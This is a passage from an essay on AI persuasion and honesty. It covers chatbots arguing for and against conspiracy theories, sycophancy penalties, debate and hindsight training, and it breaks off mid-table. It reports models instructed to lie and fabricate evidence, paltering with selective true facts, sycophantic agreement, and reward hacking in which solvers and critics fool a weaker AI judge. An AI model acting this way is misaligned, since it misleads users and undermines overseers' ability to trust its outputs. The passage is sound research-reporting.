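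People also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from a chatbot. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some thought they were talking to a person and some to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something whose opinion they could not change. This may not hold for politics, because participants may not have cared enough about questions like exercise times to argue with anyone. If it does hold, Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants did not know what they were talking to, may have underestimated how persuasive a chatbot is when people know it is one.

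Two experiments come closer to everyday political use. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with language models that had not been instructed to persuade them. After five exchanges, Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among these voters had grown from under one point to nearly five. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 election. In their experiment, researching political questions with a chatbot increased people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can answer accurately and still favour one side by choosing which facts to include. The American study tested models from 2024. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to different assistants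 for a year and then asked them privately what they believe.

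## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

A chatbot that favours one side does less harm if people are easier to persuade of true claims than false ones. Aristotle expected truth to win when both sides argue with equal skill. Language models make this easier to test, because one model can argue either side fluently.

### Reasons to expect a truth advantage

A true claim usually has more evidence behind it than a false one, so its defenders should have more to say. The defender of a false claim also risks contradicting something the listener already knows or can work out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue for assigned answers to quiz questions. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will have on day 10. The answer is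 day 9, but the model sometimes had to argue for day 5, and it conceded in 54% of those conversations.

People also check what others tell them. In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for this that protect them from misinformation while letting them learn from each other. Listeners compare a claim with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Sperber and colleagues consider honesty the bigger worry, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly. Their argument is partly evolutionary. If listeners were easy to fool, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them.

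Mercier's *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) reviewed the psychological evidence and concluded that people are not strongly gullible. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) developed the idea and, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary, argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers fail. Mercier thinks that advertising, when it works, often does so because the choice hardly matters, as when an appealing advertisement leads someone to pick one of two nearly identical sodas. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts this but objects that responding to such minor cues also gives manipulators an opening.

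Vigilance can also lapse. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group of believers who do not welcome dissent and seem to have stopped checking claims that matter a great deal to them. If vigilance evolved to protect people from harm, it should be strongest where a mistake would hurt them personally. A buyer inspects a used car more carefully than a voter checks a claim about trade policy because, as Caplan argued, the voter's own mistake does her almost no harm.

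### Why a liar may do as well

An invented example shows when better evidence should help. Ten clues bear on a question, and each has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, so typically seven support the truth and three support the falsehood. Speakers mention only the clues that help them. A listener starts undecided and takes every clue at face value. Each clue the listener hears multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

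| Speaker | Clues presented | Listener's belief in the speaker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the truth | 7 | 99.7% |
| Defends the falsehood with real clues | 3 | 93% |
| Defends the falsehood and invents four clues | 7 | 99.7% |
| Defends either, with time for only three clues | 3 | 93% |

True claims persuade better than false ones only if the speakers cannot invent evidence and have time to present all the evidence they have. Even then the advantage is small, because three real clues are enough to convince someone who never hears the other seven.

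A more suspicious listener could do much better. If she knows that ten clues exist and hears only three, she can assume that the missing seven point against the speaker's answer, which lowers her belief in it to about 3%. But people seldom know how much evidence there is, and this reasoning fails against a liar who invents enough clues to reach ten.

It is also hard to stop and check claims in a live conversation. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, methods of making AI more persuasive mostly made it less accurate, and listeners had only minutes to assess a stream of claims. A friendly manner may make them check even less. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the less people held on to their usual doubts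 about machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people tools to verify the answers made them more sceptical.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* has since alerted readers to inconsistent screening of participants and errors in the public dataset. Costello and his colleagues say that a corrected analysis gives results of similar size, which *Science* was evaluating when it issued the notice. Even if the result stands, it can't show that true claims persuade better than false ones, because the AI argued only against the theories.

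Researchers then tested persuasion both for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model, which was randomly instructed to argue for or against it. In the first three experiments, the researchers kept only people whose initial belief was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, so that it had room to rise or fall.

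The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with most of its safety training undone and with explicit permission to lie and invent evidence. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which was also about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them, despite OpenAI's standard safeguards.

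In both experiments, participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and the AI itself as more informative and collaborative. It also raised their trust in AI more. Participants therefore approved more of the misleading side, even though both sides shifted beliefs about equally. Novelty may be part of the reason, because most people have heard the official account of a famous event but not the details of a theory about it.

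The AI's claims were less accurate when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. An automated fact-checker with web search rated their accuracy from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, the average score was 77 for conversations promoting a theory and 89 for those debunking one. But the model did not need to make false claims constantly. Even in the first experiment, only about 20% of the promoting AI's claims scored below 40, compared with 10% of the debunking AI's.

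These results come from people who were undecided, and the researchers measured belief right after the conversation. Some of the theories may also be partly true, so an AI arguing for one was not necessarily arguing for a falsehood. Participants chose their own theories, and common topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the origin of COVID-19, on which informed people still disagree. Debunking did produce more of the very large changes in belief.

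Corrections worked well. Afterwards, the researchers told participants in the promoting condition that the AI might have misled them. A second AI, which had the transcript, then rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. Belief typically fell below its original level, but the conditions were about as favourable for a correction as they can be. Outside the laboratory, the person making the correction rarely knows exactly what the other person heard, and may reach them months later or never.

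### Forbidding the AI to lie

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Debunking still lowered belief by about 11 points, but promotion now raised it by less than 5. The average accuracy of both sides' claims was about 90 out of 100.

Part of this drop came from the roughly 15% of promoting conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory as instructed. Often it began by doing so, then started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. The overall average implies that the remaining promoting conversations raised belief by about 8 points.

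The fairest comparison uses only theories that the model would argue both for and against. On those theories, debunking was ahead by 3.2 points, with an error range of 0.2 to 6.1. So the instruction gave truth an advantage, but much of its benefit came from making the model change sides.

The 8 points that remained show how much a speaker can persuade people by paltering. Someone promoting the theory that NASA faked the Moon landings could truthfully say that the flag seems to wave in the pictures, that NASA probably erased the original recordings of the first moonwalk, and that the American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. He would leave out the rod that held up the flag and the surviving copies of the broadcast.

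In the first three experiments, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points respectively in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. This suggests that removing false statements from a misleading case will not remove all of its persuasive power. It does not prove that accurate claims alone caused the increase, since accuracy was not randomly assigned and some theories have more true facts in their favour than others.

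Models that are free to lie rarely mislead people with true statements alone. Jones and colleagues looked for false and misleading statements in 3,563 conversations, some with human persuaders. About half of the conversations contained false statements, but only 51 contained misleading statements without any false ones. A rule against lying would therefore change how persuaders mislead people as well as how often, replacing errors that a fact-checker can catch with omissions that are harder to identify. The people who coded the transcripts agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category.

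The fourth experiment compared four leading models that kept their normal safeguards but were allowed to lie. Truth had no consistent advantage in changing beliefs. The models differed in how readily they promoted conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, almost always refused. Refusals protect users well, but they reflect the developer's training and have little to do with the strength of the arguments, so another developer could train a model that complies.

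### Learning whom to trust

People who cannot judge a claim may still be able to judge the adviser who makes it. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, describes experiments by Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting people were also the best at telling who deserved trust. The explanation is that people learn by trusting others and sometimes discovering that they were wrong to, so they cannot learn in this way from mistakes they never discover.

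Jones and colleagues tested how much an adviser's record of being right affects its persuasiveness. They gave participants 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, hard enough that people got only about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model arguing for an assigned answer. Over the first four conversations, the adviser built up a record of being always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

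| Question in the fifth conversation | Told the right answers? | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was sure of and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

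People learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they were told the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. (The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. Both advisers were arguing for a false answer in that conversation, so it does not mean that falsehood beat truth.)

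Feedback didn't protect people completely. Among those unsure of their answer, 61% still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. Feedback can also make a trusted adviser more dangerous. When people had been told that the model succeeded four times, it persuaded 67% of them to give up a correct answer they were sure of, compared with 38% when they had not been told. An adviser that is honest on small matters could use the trust it earns to mislead people on a large one.

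The results also suggest that people begin with high trust in AI and lower it when they see failures, the reverse of what the researchers expected. In the first conversation of an experiment comparing language models with human advisers, the models persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with them, while the human advisers persuaded 50%. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a model or a human, but nearly all of those talking to a model guessed correctly.

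Some participants noticed errors but did not act on them. In the second experiment, where people received no feedback, they later rated the consistently wrong adviser as having made more mistakes than the consistently right one, yet they had followed both equally often. Even people who received feedback could not tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had been told to mislead them, and thought the two about equally likely. People might therefore respond to a manipulative chatbot as if it were merely careless.

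The experiments took place in a single session, with no payment for correct answers, and three of the four used students. People might be more careful with a medical decision, but they would rarely get such quick and reliable feedback on it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a tax cut will raise wages may never learn whether the answer was right, and slanted newspapers benefit from the same lack of feedback.

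### Confidence and the advantage of truth

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the models were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. A model's record could distort this comparison, so the researchers pooled the conversations in which that record did not depend on whether the model's current answer was true. In these conversations, the models persuaded people who disagreed with them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood.

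The advantage grew with confidence, from about one percentage point among participants who were 50% confident in their answer to about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade, but had less effect on people who were wrong. Someone who knows why an answer is right can presumably spot a bad argument against it, while someone who is guessing has little to compare the argument with.

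The advantage of true answers also depended on conversation. When the adviser said an answer was correct without giving reasons, people were no more likely to accept true answers than false ones. This supports Aristotle's view, because it suggests that argument can expose the weakness of a false position.

The 17-point advantage of true claims is most useful when someone argues for the truth, and it does little for people who hear from only one adviser. Of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. If an adviser contradicted 100 people who were that confident, 55 of them would start out right and 45 wrong. At the rates Jones and colleagues estimated, 60% of those who were right would switch, leaving 22 right, and 77% of those who were wrong would switch, adding about 35. The total would rise only from 55 to 57. If the adviser contradicted only the people who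 were right, only 22 of the 100 would be right at the end.

In the final conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. This gap was larger than the model's, which succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, although the difference between the two gaps was not statistically clear. People did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected at the start, succeeding 26% of the time. They may find lying difficult or uncomfortable. If so, some of the truth advantage in ordinary conversation comes from the speaker's discomfort, and a language model that argues either side without difficulty would remove that part.

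Models have sometimes shown something like the same weakness. Across the experiments, they conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 when defending the truth. All the concessions came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5, which Jones and colleagues used in the last experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. By then they had dropped the questions that led to the most concessions, including the one about sourdough, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded on the remaining questions too. A model that follows instructions more reliably is also better at lying when instructed to. GPT-5.2's refusals in the conspiracy experiments show that a developer can make a model less likely to follow such instructions.

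The truth advantage that models did show may have another explanation. The true answer was generally also the one the model would have given if not told what to say, and models may argue better for answers that their training made more likely. If so, a model trained on a widespread error might be more persuasive when defending the error than when correcting it.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability had more correct answers to begin with, but were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. A model that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to win the argument, even after Jones and colleagues controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so they can't be sure that it caused the difference.

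### Belief and sharing

A belief affects public discourse only if the person who holds it passes it on or acts on it. Participants in the conspiracy theory research also wrote mock social media posts, and truth had a much clearer advantage there. Talking to the debunking AI made the posts much more accurate, while talking to the promoting AI had little effect on their accuracy. People could therefore come to believe a theory more strongly without repeating it.

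Reputation is a plausible reason. In experiments with 3,656 people, Sacha Altay, Anne-Sophie Hacquin and Hugo Mercier (2022) found that a source lost more trust by sharing one false story among true ones than it gained by sharing one true story among false ones. Most participants said they would want payment to share a false story. Someone whose belief in a plot has risen from 50% to 64% may reasonably decide they are still too unsure to risk looking foolish by sharing it. Repeating a solid objection they have just learned would be less risky.

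This result may differ from the Twitter data, in which false stories spread further than true ones, because the experiment asked everyone to write a post. On a real platform people choose whether to post, and a small minority does most of the sharing of false news, so most people's caution does little to limit it. The posts in the experiment were also mock posts, so nobody gained followers by writing something outrageous.

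Concern for reputation favours true claims only when the audience thinks less of people for being wrong. In the village that revered its founder as a saint, it would help the error persist.

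## Changing what AI systems are rewarded for

Although a person who shares a false story may lose other people's trust, training does not penalize a language model's reply for being false if the reward counts only approval or belief shift. Developers can change the reward so that false or misleading replies score worse, but someone then has to decide which replies are false or misleading.

### A penalty for agreement

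The most direct change is to take points off replies that endorse a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues, who worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic, also worked out how large the penalty has to be:

corrected score = score − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the reply endorses a false belief and 0 otherwise. They chose λ so that the trained model agrees with false beliefs no more often than the original model did, and otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary preference training would have produced. With each reply weighted by e^(β × score), the answer is

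λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing replies / average weight of corrections)

or zero if that is negative.

In the earlier example, agreeing replies scored 0.2, corrections scored 0, and training at β = 5 raised agreement from 40% to 64%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.2, which brings agreement back to 40%. Agreement goes no lower than that, so a model that often agreed with mistakes before training will still do so afterwards.

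The penalty also doesn't stop training from making the agreeing replies more charming. In the earlier example where a few of the agreeing replies were especially charming, the penalty at β = 2 is 0.56, and agreement with mistakes again stays at 40%. But every agreeing reply loses the same 0.56 points, so training still favours the charming ones, and their share of the agreeing replies rises from 5% to 89%.

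Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is the smallest that works, but did not train a model with it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several replies. In full training, a model could learn to evade the program that detects agreement, for example by accepting a user's framing of a question without quite endorsing the answer.

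The penalty is meant to apply only when the model agrees with a mistaken user, so someone also has to decide which users are mistaken. This is easy for quiz questions but much harder for questions like whether rent control helps tenants. A developer who could not tell might penalise all agreement instead. Suppose 1,000 users each state a belief, and 800 of them are right. The model agrees with 95% of the true beliefs and 64% of the false ones. Applying the 0.2 penalty to everybody at β = 5 lowers these rates to 87% and 40%. The model then corrects about 49 more mistaken users but wrongly contradicts about 60 more who were right. Its truth-tracking gap widens from 0.31 to 0.47, but it makes more errors overall because most users were right.

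### Whether less sycophantic models also ignore evidence

Something like this blanket penalty may already have affected real models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half the suggestions were wrong, and half would have corrected a mistake the model had made. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looked far less sycophantic. But it adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 resisted most suggestions and gave trustworthy sources hardly more weight than users.

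In another test, the researchers told the models that only a private grader would see the answer. The models followed the user's mistake about as often as before. This suggests that they give too much weight to a user's claim as evidence, rather than agreeing only to please. If so, taking approval out of the reward may not be enough to stop them from following users' mistakes. But a habit learned by pleasing users could also persist when no user is watching.

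Training experiments can show what makes a model stubborn, which comparing two finished models cannot. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insisted that it was wrong. They then checked whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when shown real evidence. They tested each model on four sets of questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the training made the model give in to pressure less often. In nine of those 12, it also made the model less responsive to evidence on at least one of two measures. In the worst case, a Llama model gave in 33 percentage points less often but corrected itself about 50 points less often. Training for both goals at once worked better, but in seven of the 16 combinations the model still did not improve on both.

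A change of instructions may avoid the trade-off. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. When the researchers asked six models to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, sycophancy fell close to zero and the models still responded to genuine evidence. This makes sense because good evidence usually favors one answer, whereas users can have opposite hunches about the same question.

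### A penalty for dishonest tactics

When a model's job is to persuade, the developer can penalise how it does so. Wei and colleagues, whose simulated prosecutors learned to invent evidence, tried this with a list of 11 forbidden tactics, including false information, misrepresentation, threats and dictating the verdict. A language model read each trial and recorded which tactics the prosecutor had used. The reward became

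reward = belief shift + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

A prosecutor who moves the juror from 0.10 to 0.90 honestly earns 0.80, plus the small layout bonus. If he uses three kinds of forbidden tactic, he earns 0.90 less and would have scored higher by saying nothing. The penalty depends on how many kinds of tactic he uses, not how often he uses each one, so inventing five more pieces of evidence after the first does not increase it.

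Wei and colleagues combined the penalty with written guidance that defined all the permitted and forbidden tactics. They also tried first training the models to imitate clean speeches, which contained no forbidden tactics, by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. The results after 200 training steps were as follows:

| | Forbidden tactics, 4B model | Forbidden tactics, 8B model | Belief shift, 4B model | Belief shift, 8B model |
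|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and guidance | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Penalty, guidance and clean speeches | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The models have about 4 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Combining all three worked best, and gave both models about the same balance of persuasiveness and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. But the gain in persuasiveness was much smaller than when Wei and colleagues rewarded belief shift alone, which raised belief shift by about 76% in the smaller model and 132% in the larger one.

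Without the penalty, the effects of guidance and clean speeches did not last. At the start, guidance alone reduced forbidden tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Training the models to imitate GPT-5.4-mini's speeches as well raised the reductions to 45% and 16%. Once training began to reward belief shift, the models quickly went back to the forbidden tactics, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less. In some trials, a model's written reasoning included a note of which tactics were forbidden, and those tactics then appeared in its speech.

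Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognise fabricated evidence. The models became almost perfect at it but used about as many forbidden tactics as before, so being able to recognise a lie is evidently not enough to stop a model from telling it. The penalty, by contrast, changed what the models did without making them much better at spotting fabrications.

The same language model applied the penalty and measured the result, so some of the improvement could reflect a shift to tactics it failed to detect. The human check described earlier is fairly reassuring, since it covered trials from penalised models. A bigger problem is that no item on the list covers leaving out evidence that favours the defendant, so a prosecutor could still mislead with true statements without being penalised. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics such as dictating the verdict, while distortion of the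 facts proved harder to remove.

### Debate before a judge

Real trials deal with one-sided evidence by giving the defendant a lawyer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner, which receives the reward. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, which would make honesty the best strategy. Nobody has to label the true answer in advance, because the judge decides after hearing both sides.

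The most encouraging early result came from Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), whose debaters could read a story that the judges could not. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues usually found the opposite when they made a single chatbot more persuasive. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can point out what a persuasive speaker leaves out.

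Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on a topic where people already had strong opinions. They asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Some sessions had two GPT-4o debaters, and others had a single GPT-4o adviser assigned to a side at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

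The single adviser was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, changing the minds of 75% of people who started out wrong, compared with 51% of people who started out right when it argued for the wrong answer. But more people started out right than wrong, so it had more chances to mislead people than to correct them. Debate misled fewer people. Among those with mainstream views, a correct answer changed to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the adviser.

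In a newer study of 507 people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single adviser again made no improvement. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because each question had two possible answers and a group that started at 41% would have reached about 50% by guessing again. After hearing both sides, more than four people in ten still preferred the false answer.

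One reason to expect truth to do well in a debate is that a debater can defend it without believing it. When Jones and colleagues assigned human persuaders to argue for true answers, those who had originally got the question wrong succeeded about as often (57%) as those who had got it right (55%). Language models may behave differently. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier study (2025) by Carro's group, found that models argued best for positions they already held. This finding supports Irving's hope only to the extent that the models' beliefs are true.

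### When AI systems judge the debate

Developers cannot hire people to judge millions of training debates, so they would have to use AI judges, which benefit less from debate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been due to chance. A small Gemma model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, about what it would have scored by guessing. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) gives an example of an AI judge picking a persuasive wrong answer over the correct one and rating its confidence at four out of five.

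Adding judges does not necessarily help. Carro and colleagues put seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave them different starting beliefs and let them discuss the debate. Judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong and outnumbered adopted it only 8.6% of the time. Condorcet's theorem fails similarly when all the voters rely on the same source of information. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion moved judges toward the truth. Human judges did best when they simply voted and the votes of more confident judges counted for more, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

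Training a model on debates tests the judge more severely than a single debate does, because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems whose answers they knew but did not use for training. (RLAIF is preference training with an AI judge in place of people, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well.) One model both solved problems and criticised solutions, and a weaker model judged. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

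Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. The gain in peak accuracy was small, but with a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This stability matters more when nobody knows the right answers, because developers can't tell when to stop training.

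The method worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long replies. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but it also stops an honest critic from explaining a complicated error. Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier problems, found that the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Mathematics is also a favourable test of debate, since an error in a proof is easier to point to than a misleading choice of facts about immigration.

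### Judging replies by what happens later

Unlike a judge, who has to decide on the strength of the arguments, a customer who buys a television eventually finds out whether it works. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this difference to change when people give feedback. Their chatbot advised shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and only the chatbot could see which products had it. In ordinary preference training, a simulated shopper rated the conversation as soon as it ended, while in hindsight training the shopper rated it after learning whether the purchase had the feature.

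The outcomes can be simulated because the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said. A chatbot can raise a shopper's hopes by claiming a television has an 8K screen, but the claim does not change the screen. So even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no reason to exaggerate.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 real people shop with one of the two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
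|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing counted as a benefit of zero, and buying a product without the required feature counted as −1. So, on average, people advised by the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better to buy nothing, though they were satisfied at the time.

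The method works only if the outcome reveals the mistake. People in the study who bought nothing learned nothing further about the products, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. Where the real outcome may never become clear, as with a tax cut's effect on wages, a simulated outcome would only reproduce the simulating model's assumptions. Hindsight may not help with flattery about personal quarrels either, because a user whose chatbot convinced her that she was right in a quarrel with her sister may still believe it a year later, even if the two no longer speak.

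*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed people who used a language model's guidance in everyday life rather than in a simulated shop. It found that their first ratings and later reflections often disagreed, though it did not train a model on either. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on what users write after each response. If a user points out an error, the model learns to avoid that response. A user's next message arrives much sooner than a real outcome, but it is less reliable. A user may write "That's wrong" because they have found a mistake or because they dislike the truth, and a model that cannot tell the difference could learn to be more sycophantic.

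A developer might object that honest chatbots will lose customers to a more flattering rival. In the shop study, the two chatbots got nearly the same immediate ratings, which is some reason for optimism, though with about 100 people in each group the study could have missed a difference of up to about 0.3 points. The shoppers also wanted a fact they had no opinion about. In Naveed and Fain's political discussions, users were clearly less satisfied with the chatbot that put accuracy first. Honesty probably lowers approval only slightly when users have no view of their own, and more when it means contradicting them.

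Whether the developer gains anything in return depends on who bears the consequences of bad advice. A shop has to take back the televisions, so it has a reason to pay for hindsight training. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions never learns that a flattered user failed to apologize to someone, so it has less reason to. Yu and Rau found that heavy praise lowers trust, which limits how much the company's rivals can flatter users, but they can still flatter slightly more than is good for anyone.

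### Written standards and what models do

A standard that applied to every developer would remove the advantage a developer gains when its system flatters users. Owain Evans and colleagues proposed one in *Truthful AI* (2021), under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are too likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Inspectors would not have to prove intent to deceive, which is difficult even with people. Institutions would test systems before and after release.

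Evans and colleagues recognized that political interests could capture an institution given this job and use it for censorship and propaganda. An error in its standards would also appear in every chatbot at once. These dangers are smallest for claims that people on all sides would check in the same way, such as whether a television has an 8K screen. On contested questions, a more modest standard could require a system to report the disagreement accurately.

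No such standard binds the whole industry, but large developers publish their own rules. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as a public framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's summary of the 2025 version lists "Seek the truth together" as one of the principles. In that version, OpenAI told its models to help users rather than flatter them, and to give the same facts however a user phrases the question. According to the summary, users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so a company building a companion app might be free to switch some of them off.

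Anthropic set stricter terms in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which rules out flattery, white lies, and paltering, or creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Anthropic also asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, for example by offering balanced perspectives. Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document.

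These statements describe what the companies want, and test results are mixed on how far they achieve it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported on the greatly expanded Model Spec of February 2025 and OpenAI's wish for a less sycophantic ChatGPT. Two months later, despite its rule against flattery, OpenAI released the update it had to withdraw.

Published rules also leave a lot of room for models to differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the ten models that Yu and Rau compared, which fits Anthropic's stated aims. But Anthropic also makes Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions nearly four times as often as Opus 5. Nobody could have predicted that difference from reading Anthropic's constitution. It is also unclear which of the two follows the constitution better, since Sonnet 5 gives way to mistaken users and Opus 5 resists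 good evidence.

The promise to protect users' independent judgment is the hardest to check because a single reply rarely shows whether it has been kept. A chatbot could give balanced answers every day and still leave people less able or less willing to think without it. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to different chatbots for several months, then test how well those people judge new claims without one.

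## Changing how public claims are ranked, checked and regulated

Better training can make a chatbot more honest, but it does not affect false claims that people write themselves, or systems whose developers do not care about honesty. Platforms and governments can also attach corrections to posts, change the order of a feed, help people judge what they read, or pass laws.

### How Community Notes chooses corrections

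On X, volunteers in a programme called Community Notes write short notes about posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X scores the notes by bridging-based ranking, which promotes content rated highly by people who usually disagree, and shows the public only the notes that score high enough.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method, using the programme's original name. A program predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

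predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who find most notes helpful. The program also gives every rater and every note a viewpoint, a positive or negative number, by finding the numbers that best explain all the ratings. It uses no information about anyone's politics. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints is added to the predicted rating, so matching signs raise the prediction and opposite signs lower it. The note term is the support that raters' generosity and shared viewpoints can't explain. To appear in public, a note needs a note term of at least 0.40 and must meet some other conditions.

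In an invented example, 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of 1. The overall mean is 0.2, and all the rater terms are zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
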